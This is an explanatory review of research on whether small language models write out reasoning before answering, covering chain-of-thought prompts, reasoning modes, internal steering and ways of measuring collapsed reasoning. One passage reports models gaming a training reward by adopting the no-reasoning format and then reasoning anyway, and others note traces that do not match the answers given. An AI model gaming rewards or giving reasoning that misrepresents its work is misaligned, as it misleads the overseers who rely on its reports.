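# Controlling whether small language models reason before answering: prompts compared with internal steering

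## What it means for a small model to reason before it answers

A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It can answer a question immediately or first write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. Users can request these steps with a chain-of-thought prompt, or request only the final answer with a direct prompt. Small language models, meaning those with up to about 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), do not always respond in the requested form.

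A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. How many apples does it have? *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) shows two replies to this grade-school word problem. One gives only the answer 27. The other subtracts 20 from 23 to get 3, adds 6 and answers 9. These replies illustrate a large model under two different prompts, but a small model's replies take the same two forms, and it can give only an answer even when prompted to show the steps.

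A user who gets the bare reply is less likely to have a correct answer and has no way to find out what went wrong. From 27 alone, nobody can tell whether the model subtracted badly, overlooked the purchase or guessed. The loss is easy to miss because a program that extracts only the final number treats both replies alike. This failure is called collapsed reasoning, in which the model gives an answer but the expected reasoning is missing, empty or incomplete. The opposite failure also occurs. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) shows a 30-billion-parameter model that wrote out its working on a fraction problem after being told to give only the final answer.

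The effect of reasoning on accuracy depends on the problem. Wei and colleagues found little or no benefit from written steps on problems that take a single operation, but the difference can be very large on harder problems. Qwen3, a family of openly downloadable models from the Chinese company Alibaba, has a reasoning mode that users can switch on and off. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives results for both settings. Turning the mode on raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score from 88.6% to 97.2% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and from 31.0% to 81.4% on the 2024 AIME, a much harder American school competition.

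### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers. The list at a given layer is the token's hidden state. Qwen3's two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, have 28 layers each, and the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models have 36.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, write the computation down compactly, leaving out a normalisation step. If $h_i^{(l)}$ is the hidden state of token $i$ on entering layer $l$, then the layer computes

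$$h_i^{(l+0.5)} = h_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{ATTN}\big(h_1^{(l)},\dots,h_i^{(l)}\big), \qquad h_i^{(l+1)} = h_i^{(l+0.5)} + \mathrm{FF}\big(h_i^{(l+0.5)}\big).$$

The attention part, ATTN, brings in information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward part, FF, works on each token separately. Both add their result to the hidden state instead of replacing it, so a researcher can intervene by adding another vector at the same place.

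In attention, each layer multiplies a token's hidden state by learned matrices to compute three more lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The layer compares the current token's query with the keys of all tokens up to and including that one, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and uses these to take a weighted sum of the values. Later tokens cannot influence earlier ones, so a token's keys and values stay the same once computed, and software stores them in the key-value cache instead of recomputing them. The model uses this cache for every new token, so altering it can affect everything the model writes afterwards.

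After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same reply each time. Sampling draws a token at random according to these probabilities, and a higher temperature setting gives less probable tokens a better chance of being drawn. For Qwen3's reasoning mode, the Qwen Team used a temperature of 0.6 and sampled from at most the 20 most probable tokens. Under sampling, the same prompt can produce a reply with reasoning on one run and only an answer on the next, so a single reply is weak evidence of how often a model reasons.

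A chat model receives the whole conversation as one continuous text. A chat template adds markers that show where the user's message begins and ends, and a final marker that opens the model's turn. The user can also write the first words of that turn, called a prefill, and the model continues from them. A prefill can encourage reasoning or prevent it. Ariel and colleagues obtained what they call forced answers by prefilling the opening of the answer and stopping the model after at most 16 more tokens, which leaves no room for reasoning steps.

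### Why written steps can help

A model with 28 layers that has to answer immediately has only 28 layers of processing between the end of the question and the first token of the answer. If a problem needs a longer series of operations, each using the result of the one before, the model may not be able to complete them.

The model can get around the limit by writing a token, which is the only way the output of layer 28 can return to the first layer. Once the model has written that 3 apples remain, the 3 enters at the first layer, and the addition can start from it. Attention alone isn't enough, because at layer 10 it can use only what the model had computed for earlier tokens before they entered layer 10. Writing fifty tokens of working gives the model fifty more passes through all 28 layers.

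Li and colleagues made the argument precise by proving that a transformer (the standard design of language models) with fixed depth and fixed numerical precision can solve only problems in the class AC⁰ if it answers immediately. These are the problems that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve with constant depth and moderate size. If the transformer writes $T$ steps first, and the length of its hidden states grows slowly with the input, it can compute anything that a circuit of $T$ gates can. They then trained transformers on four synthetic tasks. Modular addition, which can be done largely in parallel, needed little depth. The other tasks were composing permutations, squaring a number repeatedly and evaluating a circuit, which theorists believe require one operation after another. On these, models that answered immediately needed great depth or failed, while models that wrote out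 steps succeeded once their depth passed a small threshold.

The number of steps also matters. In Li and colleagues' analysis, a chain that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length does not take the model beyond AC⁰. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, an earlier theoretical paper, finds a clear gain when the chain grows in proportion to the input. Under standard conjectures and with a slight change to the usual design, a transformer can then recognise every pattern that a finite-state machine can check. A very short chain of reasoning may therefore add nothing. But these results concern ever longer inputs and what some setting of the parameters could achieve, so they do not establish that a particular trained model with a billion parameters makes good use of its steps.

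Jiao, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models*, think the explanation from depth is incomplete because it leaves out the model's uncertainty about which task the prompt poses. They say worked examples lead the model to split a problem into sub-tasks that it already mastered in pretraining, the first and longest phase of training. The two explanations are compatible, but theirs suggests why a model might write steps and still gain nothing, because splitting up a problem is of little use to a model that cannot solve the parts.

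Wei and colleagues tested whether extra tokens help regardless of their content, using LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, and GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. The model solved 6.5% of the problems when it answered directly and 14.3% when it wrote a chain of thought first. It solved 6.4% when it wrote a row of dots instead of the steps and 6.1% when it gave the reasoning after the answer, so the content and position of the reasoning both mattered. However, *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reports that, with suitable training, transformers do gain from meaningless filler tokens on certain problems that they can solve in parallel. This fits the mechanism above, since a dot carries no intermediate result back to the first layer but does give the model another position in which to compute. The finding also means that a visible chain of thought need not record the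 computation that produced the answer.

### Base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models

A base model has only been pretrained, and it continues whatever text it receives. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further on requests and suitable replies, so it will usually write out steps if a user asks for them. A reasoning model has been trained to write a reasoning trace, a marked-off part of the reply that comes before the answer and is often much longer than it.

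Reasoning training changes how models behave at every size that researchers have compared. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) tests reasoning models against instruction-tuned ones, including pairs from the same family. The three reasoning behaviours that the training strengthened most remained more common in the reasoning models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. For behaviours that the training barely changed, the instruction-tuned models caught up as size increased.

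Qwen3 combines a reasoning model and an ordinary chat model in one set of parameters. The Qwen Team trained the largest models on a mix of examples, some with a full reasoning trace and some with an empty trace followed directly by the response. The smaller models learned both modes from the larger ones. A developer can turn reasoning off through a setting in the chat template. According to *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026), this setting prefills an empty reasoning trace in the model's turn, and the model then responds directly, as it was trained to do.

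The off switch is therefore a piece of text. It works because the model learned to associate an empty trace with a direct response, but nothing in the software stops the model from reasoning in the response itself. *HyperThink* (2026) points out that replies in this mode can still contain step-by-step solutions. *Interactive-Policy Distillation with Bidirectional Propose-and-Verify* (2026) gives a related reason for using small base models, rather than switchable models with reasoning off, when training on a larger model's output. With switchable models, its researchers could not easily have told whether an improvement came from the new training or from existing reasoning skills that the model used despite the switch.

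### The size threshold of 2022

Wei and colleagues elicited reasoning by example. Before the real question they placed eight sample questions with worked solutions, and they compared the results with a prompt that showed bare answers. On GSM8K the effect depended heavily on size:

| Model | Parameters | Solved with direct answers (%) | Solved with chain of thought (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 |
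| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |

The researchers concluded that chain-of-thought prompts improve results only at around 100 billion parameters, but their own figures show some gains in smaller models. PaLM, another Google model, gained 20 points at 62 billion parameters, and its 8-billion version improved from 26.2% to 30.5% on MAWPS, an easier collection of word problems. The small models in these experiments wrote fluent but illogical steps, and often repeated themselves or never reached an extractable answer. This differs from collapsed reasoning, in which the model gives an answer but its steps are absent or unfinished.

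Later that year Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, showed that worked examples were unnecessary. They started the model's answer with "Let's think step by step", which would now be called a prefill, and let the model continue. Then they fed the text back with a second phrase asking for the final answer. With a large GPT-3 model, accuracy rose from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K and from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, another set of arithmetic word problems. Accuracy depended heavily on the wording. On MultiArith, "First," reached 77.3%, "Let's think" 57.5%, and "Don't think. Just feel." 18.8%, about the same as no added sentence. Kojima and colleagues tried 17 models, the smallest with 0.3 billion parameters, and again the method did not work on the small ones. Even the large model sometimes failed to start reasoning and merely rephrased the question.

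The old threshold no longer holds for small models. Qwen3's 0.6-billion-parameter base model solves 59.6% of GSM8K with a chain of thought, slightly more than PaLM did in 2022 with 900 times as many parameters. (The prompt included four examples for Qwen3 and eight for PaLM.) Training explains much of the change. The Qwen Team pretrained its models on 36 trillion tokens and devoted a separate stage of about 5 trillion to a mixture richer in science, code and reasoning. Not every small model does this well. In the same tests, Gemma-3-1B, a somewhat larger base model from Google, solved 2.2%.

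Developers also train small models to reason, mostly by distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output. The Qwen Team did this in two phases. The small model first learned from responses that larger models had written with reasoning on and off. Then it wrote its own responses in both modes, and training moved its token probabilities closer to those of a larger model. This took a tenth of the computing time of the full procedure used for the largest models. DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1 into models with as few as 1.5 billion parameters, according to *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025). It is harder to say which models gain most from a chain of thought today, partly because the answer depends on how researchers obtain the direct answers for comparison.

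### The text the model reads and the numbers it computes

Without further training, a person running such a model can influence its reasoning by changing either the text it reads or the numbers it computes from that text. The text includes the instruction, any worked examples, the template's reasoning switch and the prefill. Changing the numbers while the model runs is called internal steering. For example, a researcher can add a steering vector, a direction associated with some behaviour, to the hidden states, or alter the keys and values in the cache. Internal steering requires access to the model's internals, which openly downloadable models provide and most commercial services do not. A prompt also acts through hidden states, but it can produce only those that some text would produce. Internal steering is not limited in this way, so it may produce behaviour that no wording elicits, but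 it may also push the model into states that its training did not prepare it to handle.

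## How to tell whether the model reasoned

A reader can usually tell from a single reply whether the model worked through the problem, but comparing prompts with internal steering produces thousands of replies, so researchers need rules that a program or a second model can apply. A rule can use the tags around the reasoning trace, the length of the reply or the content of the text, and these tests often give different results.

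### Sorting replies by their trace

For reasoning models, the tags are the obvious place to start. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, sort replies into four classes without judging whether the reasoning is any good. Their software package, thinkpack, automates the sorting, which works roughly like this:

1. Check the chat template to see how the model marks its trace. Some templates supply the opening tag, so the model writes only the closing one, and a parser that expects both will miss a perfectly good trace.
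2. If the reply has no trace at all, class the trace as missing.
3. If the trace starts but never closes, class it as truncated.
4. If the tags are there with nothing between them, class it as empty.
5. Class the rest as valid. A valid trace is complete, has some content and stands clearly apart from the final answer.

When Twist and colleagues sorted 100 replies by hand, they agreed with the parser on every one. From the classes they compute the valid reasoning rate and the accuracy among replies with valid reasoning, which they call Rpass@1:

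$$\text{valid reasoning rate} = \frac{\text{replies with a valid trace}}{\text{all replies}}, \qquad \text{Rpass@1} = \frac{\text{correct replies with a valid trace}}{\text{replies with a valid trace}}.$$

They leave out Rpass@1 when ten or fewer replies have a valid trace, because the value would be too unstable. The table shows their results for four reasoning models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on 256 chemistry questions and 256 problems from GSM8K. The prompt and reply together could total up to 32,768 tokens. None of the models produced an empty trace.

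| Model | Questions | Valid (%) | Missing (%) | Truncated (%) | Accuracy, all replies (%) | Accuracy, valid traces (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Chemistry | 73.0 | 0.0 | 27.0 | 28.9 | 39.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | 98.4 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 95.3 | 96.8 |
| Olmo-3-7B | Chemistry | 83.6 | 0.0 | 16.4 | 23.8 | 28.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B | GSM8K | 99.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 96.5 | 96.9 |
| Llama-R1-8B | Chemistry | 57.4 | 42.6 | 0.0 | 32.4 | 51.7 |
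| Llama-R1-8B | GSM8K | 93.8 | 6.2 | 0.0 | 85.9 | 89.2 |
| Nemotron-7B | Chemistry | 73.0 | 0.0 | 27.0 | 34.0 | 46.5 |
| Nemotron-7B | GSM8K | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 | 94.5 |

All four models reasoned reliably on school arithmetic and much less reliably on chemistry. Llama-R1-8B, a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, skipped the reasoning trace on 43% of the chemistry questions. The other three always started a trace but often didn't finish it.

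Llama-R1-8B's percentages work out to 147 chemistry replies with a valid trace, of which 76 (52%) were correct, and 109 replies without one, of which 7 (6%) were correct. This gap doesn't establish that reasoning raised the model's accuracy, because the model may have skipped the trace mainly on questions it could not have solved anyway.

The valid reasoning rate and Rpass@1 are more useful for tracking how a change affects one model. If the rate falls while Rpass@1 holds steady, the model is reasoning less often but no worse when it does. This happened on GSM8K when Twist and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on answers without traces. The valid reasoning rate fell from 98.4% to 60.2%, while Rpass@1 rose from 96.8% to 98.4%. Researchers can use the same two measures to judge a new prompt or steering vector.

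### Truncated traces

A trace can be unfinished because the model hit the token limit or because it stopped early, and raising the limit helps only if the model hit it. In one of Twist and colleagues' runs, the fine-tuned Olmo-3-7B left 55.1% of its GSM8K traces unfinished, but only 0.4% of its replies reached the limit. Reports of a truncation rate should include the limit and how many replies reached it.

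The share of replies with unfinished traces varies between models. In *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025) set a limit of 4,096 tokens on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They found unfinished traces in 2.8% of replies from Qwen3-32B, 6.2% from Qwen3-8B and 6.8% from a Qwen3-8B that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, mostly because the models had begun to repeat themselves.

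Newer models can reach the token limit far more often. Ariel and colleagues set a limit of 30,720 tokens, which Qwen3-8B reached in 1.4% of its replies to MATH-500 problems. Qwen3.5-9B reached it in 83% of trial replies, so they left that model out of their tests of reasoning modes. Their use of greedy decoding may account for some of the looping, since the Qwen Team used sampling when it tested Qwen3's reasoning mode. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026), a study of models that take both images and text, also reports that two Qwen3.5 models lost up to 99% of their replies in reasoning mode to truncation and repetition.

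Truncated replies can easily be mistaken for bad reasoning. In Ariel and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a larger model, solved 96.3% of GSM8K problems with a chain-of-thought prompt but only 55.3% in its reasoning mode. The length limit cut off 42.2% of the reasoning-mode replies, about the same as the 41-point gap in accuracy.

The scoring program can also hide the failure by finding an answer in an unfinished trace. One rule that Jo and colleagues tried takes the last standalone capital letter anywhere in the reply as the answer. None of Qwen3-8B's unfinished replies gave a final answer, but the rule marked 42.1% of them as correct and 53.6% as wrong, and found no answer in the remaining 4.4%. It is safer to sort the replies first and then look for the answer only after the closing tag.

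### Reasoning outside the trace

A model can reason in the rest of its reply even when the trace is missing or empty. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) reports that on the 2024 AIME, Qwen3-8B averaged 11,394 tokens per reply with its reasoning mode on and still averaged 4,062 with it off. Training can encourage this. *Thinking Leakage* (2026) describes a training scheme that gave a higher reward to replies in the no-reasoning format, and models earned it by starting in that format and then reasoning anyway. A parser that checks only the tags would count all such replies as containing no reasoning.

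Length is no substitute for reading the reply, since a long one may merely restate the question. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, had GPT-5.5 read the text before each final answer and assign one of five labels:

- generic or off-topic text, such as "The answer is"
- a paraphrase of the question or of facts it supplies
- a relevant fact or assertion with no inference
- explicit reasoning, meaning at least one deduction, calculation, comparison or similar step towards the answer
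- unclear

In the cafeteria problem, "the cafeteria had 23 apples and used 20" is a paraphrase, and "23 − 20 = 3" is explicit reasoning. A single step counts as explicit reasoning, even if it is wrong. The judge saw only the question and the text, without the model's name or the final answer. Five people labelled a sample of 600 replies under the same rules. On average, they agreed with the judge 98.8% of the time on whether a reply contained explicit reasoning. This figure is somewhat inflated because a third of the sample had no text before the answer and so needed no judgement.

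How often a model reasons without its trace depends heavily on the kind of question. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-4B reasoned explicitly in 1% of its replies to yes/no questions, 49% of those to multiple-choice questions and 99.9% of those to open-ended mathematics problems. When Lei and colleagues added the instruction "Give the final answer directly without any reasoning," the figures fell to 0%, 7% and 98%. Testing only yes/no questions would have made the instruction look perfectly effective.

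Given the same instruction to reply with only the answer, Qwen3-4B solved 90.0% of GSM8K problems and Qwen3-32B solved 44.4%. The larger model gave only the answer in 93.2% of its replies, while the smaller model never did. The scores therefore don't show that the smaller model is more accurate when answering directly.

### Requested and forced answers

A model's gain from reasoning is measured as its accuracy with a chain of thought minus its accuracy when answering directly, so the measured gain shrinks if the model also reasons in its direct answers. Ariel and colleagues reviewed 20 published comparisons and found that 16 did nothing to prevent this.

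To measure the effect, they ran 29 openly downloadable models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families. The largest had 35 billion parameters, and eleven had about 8 billion or fewer. Any reasoning mode was off. Each model answered every question in three conditions:

- with a chain-of-thought prompt
- with a direct prompt that asked for the final answer without any working, which gives what they call a requested answer
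- as a forced answer (a prefilled opening and at most 16 more tokens)

Small changes to a prompt can change accuracy, so they repeated all this with 24 prompt templates, drawn at random from a bank with varied wording and layouts. The questions came from GSM8K, MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of logic and language tasks that they gave to 28 of the models. After finishing the other analyses, they tested their findings on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages.

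A prefill without a token limit would not have been enough to prevent reasoning. Lei and colleagues prefilled "The answer is" and an opening box but let the models continue for up to 8,192 tokens. On open-ended mathematics, Qwen3-4B filled the box, usually with a wrong answer, and then went on to reason in 98.9% of its replies. Even a strict limit, which rules out a full worked solution, may leave room for a brief calculation inside the box. Qwen3-235B, for instance, wrote 170 + 23 − 20 − 13 = 160 there, which might almost fit into 16 tokens.

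Ariel and colleagues call a requested answer long if it runs past 16 tokens, the limit for most forced answers, and write $w$ for the share of a model's requested answers that are long. Computing $w$ requires only counting tokens, without an answer key or a judge. To find out what the long answers contained, they had another model, Claude Opus 5, read 2,525 requested answers and check each one for at least one step that was not already in the question. Claude agreed with two human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other.

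| Benchmark | Average $w$ (%) | Long answers with a reasoning step (%) | Pairs of models that change order (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 43 | 63 | 20 |
| MATH-500 | 43 | 68 | 21 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 32 | 44 | 18 |
| HotpotQA | 37 | 20 | 21 |

At most 1% of the short answers on any benchmark contained a reasoning step, so the 16-token cut-off missed almost no reasoning. But it also counted a lot of padding as reasoning, such as restatements of the question and remarks about the format, so $w$ is an upper limit on how often a model reasons. Multiplying the first two columns suggests that the models actually reasoned in about 27% of their requested answers on GSM8K, 29% on MATH-500 and 14% on BIG-Bench Hard. Lei and colleagues found far less padding of this kind, with only 0.1% of replies given the paraphrase label. But their label is narrower, and their six models are generally newer and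 stronger than those of Ariel and colleagues, which go back to Llama 2.

Individual models also differed widely from the averages, with $w$ on GSM8K ranging from 0% for some to 100% for others. Llama-3.1-8B gave long answers to 27% of GSM8K questions, 11% of MATH-500 questions and 3% of BIG-Bench Hard questions. For Ministral 3 8B, one of six further models the researchers tested, the figures were 0.5%, 31% and 0.2%. A model's $w$ on one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to its $w$ on another. Model size does not predict $w$ either. On GSM8K, $w$ was 41% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama and nearly zero for the largest Mistral, which has 675 billion parameters.

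Ariel and colleagues compared every pair of models to see which gained more from a chain of thought, measuring the gain first against requested answers and then against forced ones. Switching from requested to forced answers reversed the order of about one pair in five, as the last column of the table shows. Changing only the template reversed the order of 4% to 8% of pairs on the first three benchmarks.

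### Evidence that the extra text causes the difference

Long requested answers were much more accurate than forced answers to the same questions. On MATH-500, 38.0% of them were correct, compared with 17.7% of forced answers and 46.9% of answers with a chain of thought. Short requested answers were slightly less accurate than forced ones, at 24.3% compared with 27.9%. Models also wrote more on harder questions, so easy questions do not explain the accuracy of the long answers.

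Rewording the request gives stronger evidence, because it changes how often a given model reasons without changing the questions. Ariel and colleagues wrote four versions of the sentence that asks for the final answer and reran both mathematics benchmarks. Between versions, $w$ changed by at least 20 percentage points in 13 models on GSM8K and 15 on MATH-500, and in all of them the accuracy of requested answers rose with $w$. The accuracy of forced answers barely changed. On GSM8K, a new wording changed which model gained more in 13% of model pairs when the researchers measured gains against requested answers, and in 1% when they measured against forced answers.

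They also tried two extreme versions. With no instruction about working, almost every GSM8K answer was long, and switching between requested and forced answers reordered half of the pairs. When they told the models, "Do not show any working under any circumstances," a third of the answers were still long, and the switch reordered 16% of the pairs. A firmer instruction reduces the problem, but no wording they tried removed it.

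### Correcting a measured gain

The value of $w$ makes it possible to estimate one kind of gain from the other. Let $C$ be a model's accuracy with a chain of thought, $F$ its accuracy with forced answers and $R$ its accuracy with requested answers. Suppose that long requested answers are as accurate as those with a chain of thought, and short ones as accurate as forced answers. Then

$$R = wC + (1-w)F, \qquad \text{so} \qquad C - R = (1-w)(C-F).$$

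The gain over requested answers is the gain over forced answers multiplied by $1-w$, the share of answers that stayed short.

Ariel and colleagues illustrate this with Qwen4-Max, a commercial model from Alibaba that they ran with its reasoning mode off. On MATH-500 it gained 16.0 points over its forced answers. When asked for only the answer, it still gave long answers to 79% of the questions, so the formula predicts a gain over requested answers of 16.0 × (1 − 0.79), or about 3.4 points. The measured gain was 2.7, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 3.9. The model was already reasoning in most of its "direct" answers, so someone who saw only the 2.7-point gain might wrongly conclude that it hardly benefits from reasoning.

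The formula is less accurate for some smaller models. Ministral 3 8B gained 59.4 points over its forced answers on MATH-500 and had a $w$ of 31%, which gives a predicted gain of 41.0 points over requested answers. The measured gain was 47.9 points, probably because the model's long requested answers were less accurate than a full chain of thought. In the median model of the whole panel, long requested answers on MATH-500 closed only about half of the gap between forced and chain-of-thought accuracy.

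Even so, the correction is good enough to rank models on mathematics. On MATH-500, ranking models by their gain over forced answers ordered 84 of the 406 model pairs differently from ranking them by their gain over requested answers. The correction reduced this number to 24 on MATH-500, and from 83 to 48 on GSM8K. It also needs few questions, because values of $w$ from 50 mathematics questions correlated at 0.99 with those from the full run.

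### How the baseline changes the conclusions

Ariel and colleagues rechecked the 2022 finding that larger models gain more from a chain of thought, using eight series of models, each containing several sizes from one developer and generation. On MATH-500, the gain over requested answers rose with size in 7 of the 8 series, but the gain over forced answers rose in only 4. On BIG-Bench Hard, the gain rose with size in 6 series over requested answers and in all 8 over forced ones. On GSM8K, it rose in 4 and 3 series, respectively. Whether the 2022 finding holds for current models therefore depends on the task and the kind of direct answer, and a statement that small models gain less (or more) means little without both.

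Comparing models by accuracy instead of size gives more consistent results. On MATH-500, each extra point of accuracy in a model's forced answers went with about 1.07 extra points of gain over those answers, compared with 0.03 for requested answers. On BIG-Bench Hard, the gain also rose more steeply with accuracy when measured against forced answers. On GSM8K, it rose with accuracy when measured against forced answers but tended to fall when measured against requested ones. Measuring against requested answers therefore makes the advantage of stronger models look smaller than it is.

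Adding examples to a prompt can even lower accuracy on one measure while raising it on another. When Ariel and colleagues placed five GSM8K questions with bare answers before the real question, accuracy fell by an average of 5.67 points for requested answers and rose by 2.87 points for forced answers. The examples had almost stopped the models from reasoning, since $w$ fell from 43.7% to 4.0%. Models that do worse after seeing examples may therefore do so only because they have stopped writing out their working.

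These differences can reduce accuracy for a team that has to choose between models. Suppose it can use a chain of thought for only a third of its models, and the rest will answer a direct prompt. If it picks the third with the largest gains over forced answers, it loses 8.8 more points of accuracy per chosen model on GSM8K than if it had used gains over requested answers, 13.1 more on MATH-500 and 3.0 more on BIG-Bench Hard. A team that does not yet know how it will run its models can reduce its risk by splitting its trial questions evenly between requested and forced answers. This gave a smaller worst-case loss than either kind alone on all four benchmarks.

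The right baseline depends on the purpose. Comparing with requested answers measures what a user will gain by changing the prompt. Comparing with forced answers comes closer to measuring the effect of reasoning itself, but prefilling the reply can have its own effects. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B gave long answers to only 4% of MATH-500 questions, yet its accuracy rose from 36.2% with requested answers to 50.7% with forced ones. Reasoning in the requested answers cannot explain this rise, because it would have increased their accuracy.

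### Where length and traces mislead

Length was not a useful sign of reasoning on HotpotQA. The answers are often long names, and only a fifth of the requested answers longer than 16 tokens contained a reasoning step. Raising the cut-off to 64 tokens caught just 13% of the answers that did contain reasoning. The correction did not help to rank the models either. A chain of thought added little (0.7 points in the median model), so small differences between requested and forced answers were enough to reorder the models. On tasks like this, a person or a model has to read the replies.

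A reader can establish that a reply contains reasoning, but the reasoning may be wrong or unrelated to the answer. Twist and colleagues had a model check 100 valid traces that Qwen3-8B had written for GSM8K problems, and it judged 94 correct. On harder tasks, the answer may not follow from the trace. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) examines 697 traces that ended in a wrong answer on a counting task. In 434 of them, nobody could have derived the model's number from the visible reasoning. Some traces described a method without doing any arithmetic, and others contradicted the answer or confirmed a number that had appeared before the counting began. Of 80 correct answers to problems above the models' capacity, 30 came with no actual count.

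## Why small models leave out the reasoning they were asked for

Experiments have shown that a model can be made to stop writing out its reasoning by putting examples with bare answers in the prompt, as Ariel and colleagues did, or by fine-tuning it on answers without reasoning traces. Neither result explains why an unaltered small model skips the steps when a prompt asks for them. The evidence on that is indirect. Small models follow instructions poorly, some prompts contain wording that calls for an immediate answer, and a model may already have an answer before it writes the first step.

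### Instructions that conflict with habit

Small models follow instructions less reliably than large ones, especially when an instruction goes against what they usually do. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, measured this on five chat models from the Qwen3.5 family with reasoning mode off. They gave each model the same questions under two instructions, the first asking for the usual response, such as the correct option, and the second asking for a wrong option, the opposite of a text's sentiment, or twice the answer to a word problem. The failure rate is how often a model repeated its answer under the second instruction, among questions it got right under the first, averaged over three wordings.

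| Parameters | Wrong option, reading test: failures (%) | Wrong option, science test: failures (%) | Opposite sentiment, film reviews: failures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 95.7 | 79.8 | 93.6 |
| 2 billion | 98.0 | 92.1 | 84.1 |
| 4 billion | 80.7 | 36.1 | 36.8 |
| 9 billion | 25.1 | 20.1 | 49.9 |
| 27 billion | 4.2 | 0.5 | 8.6 |

The smallest models could do the tasks. The 2-billion-parameter model chose the correct option for 81.1% of the reading questions when told to answer correctly and for 80.6% when told to answer incorrectly, so changing the instruction had almost no effect. Small models did better when told to double an answer. On the MAWPS word problems, the failure rate was 61% for the smallest model, about 25% for the next two and 4% for the 9-billion-parameter model.

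Wording mattered most for mid-sized models. On sentences from financial news, the 9-billion-parameter model failed to reverse the sentiment 57% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 47 percentage points across the three wordings. A model of this size may comply with one phrasing of a request and ignore another.

These failure rates probably overstate how often small models ignore an instruction. On the multiple-choice and sentiment tasks, Farajidizaji and Raina read the answer from the probabilities of the first token. To pick a wrong option on purpose, a model therefore had to identify the right one and avoid it without writing down either step.

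The gap between sizes is smaller on more ordinary instructions. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, ran Qwen3 models on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as avoiding commas or writing at least 300 words. With reasoning off, the 1.7-billion-parameter model met every instruction in 62.5% of the prompts and the 4-billion-parameter model in 73.0%. Larger models did only slightly better, with the 32-billion-parameter model reaching 76.2%. Rules about exact form seem especially hard for small models. *Marco-Bench-MIF* (2025), a multilingual benchmark, reports gaps of 40 to 60 points between small and large models on rules about commas and quotation marks.

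Letting a model reason first does not always help it follow instructions. In Senthil Kumar's tests, reasoning mode lowered the pass rate of every Qwen3 model, by 3.5 points at 1.7 billion parameters and by 0.6 to 2.4 points at larger sizes. It raised the rate for three of four Tencent Hunyuan models. In both families, it improved results on instructions that require counting or planning and worsened them on instructions about exact form.

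Some failures occurred even though the trace dealt with the instruction at length. Qwen3-1.7B planned two poems of 150 words each and ended its reply with a stated word count of 300, but the checker counted 247. Qwen3-4B had to use the letter "i" fewer than six times. It went through its planned headings word by word and reported a total of five, but the reply contained 69.

Instructions about the reasoning itself may be even harder to follow. *ReasonIF* (2025) finds that many leading reasoning models follow instructions in the final response but not in the reasoning trace. When told to reason in fewer than five words, DeepSeek-R1 answered correctly but broke the limit. It is a very large model, so size alone does not solve the problem. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025), which adds instructions to mathematics problems, finds that larger models in a series often comply better, but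 that Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B are exceptions.

None of these benchmarks measures how often a model complies with a request to reason step by step, so any link to collapsed reasoning has to be inferred. If small models tend to fall back on habits learned in training, whether they reason depends on their habit for that kind of task. In Lei and colleagues' tests, for instance, Qwen3-4B usually answered yes/no questions directly but worked through mathematics problems even when told not to. Weak instruction following could therefore lead a model to leave out requested reasoning on one task and add unwanted reasoning on another.

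### Fine-tuning on answers without traces

Many datasets for adapting a model to a new subject contain questions and answers but no reasoning traces. Twist and colleagues tested how fine-tuning on such data affects the four reasoning models whose traces they had sorted: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B, Llama-R1-8B and Nemotron-7B. They fine-tuned each one on 2,674 chemistry questions with answers that give an explanation and then a final answer, but no separate trace. Training lasted 2,000 steps, or three passes through the data, and the researchers ran every setup twice with different random seeds. Every 100 steps, they tested the model on GSM8K, on programming problems and on chemistry questions that were not in the training data.

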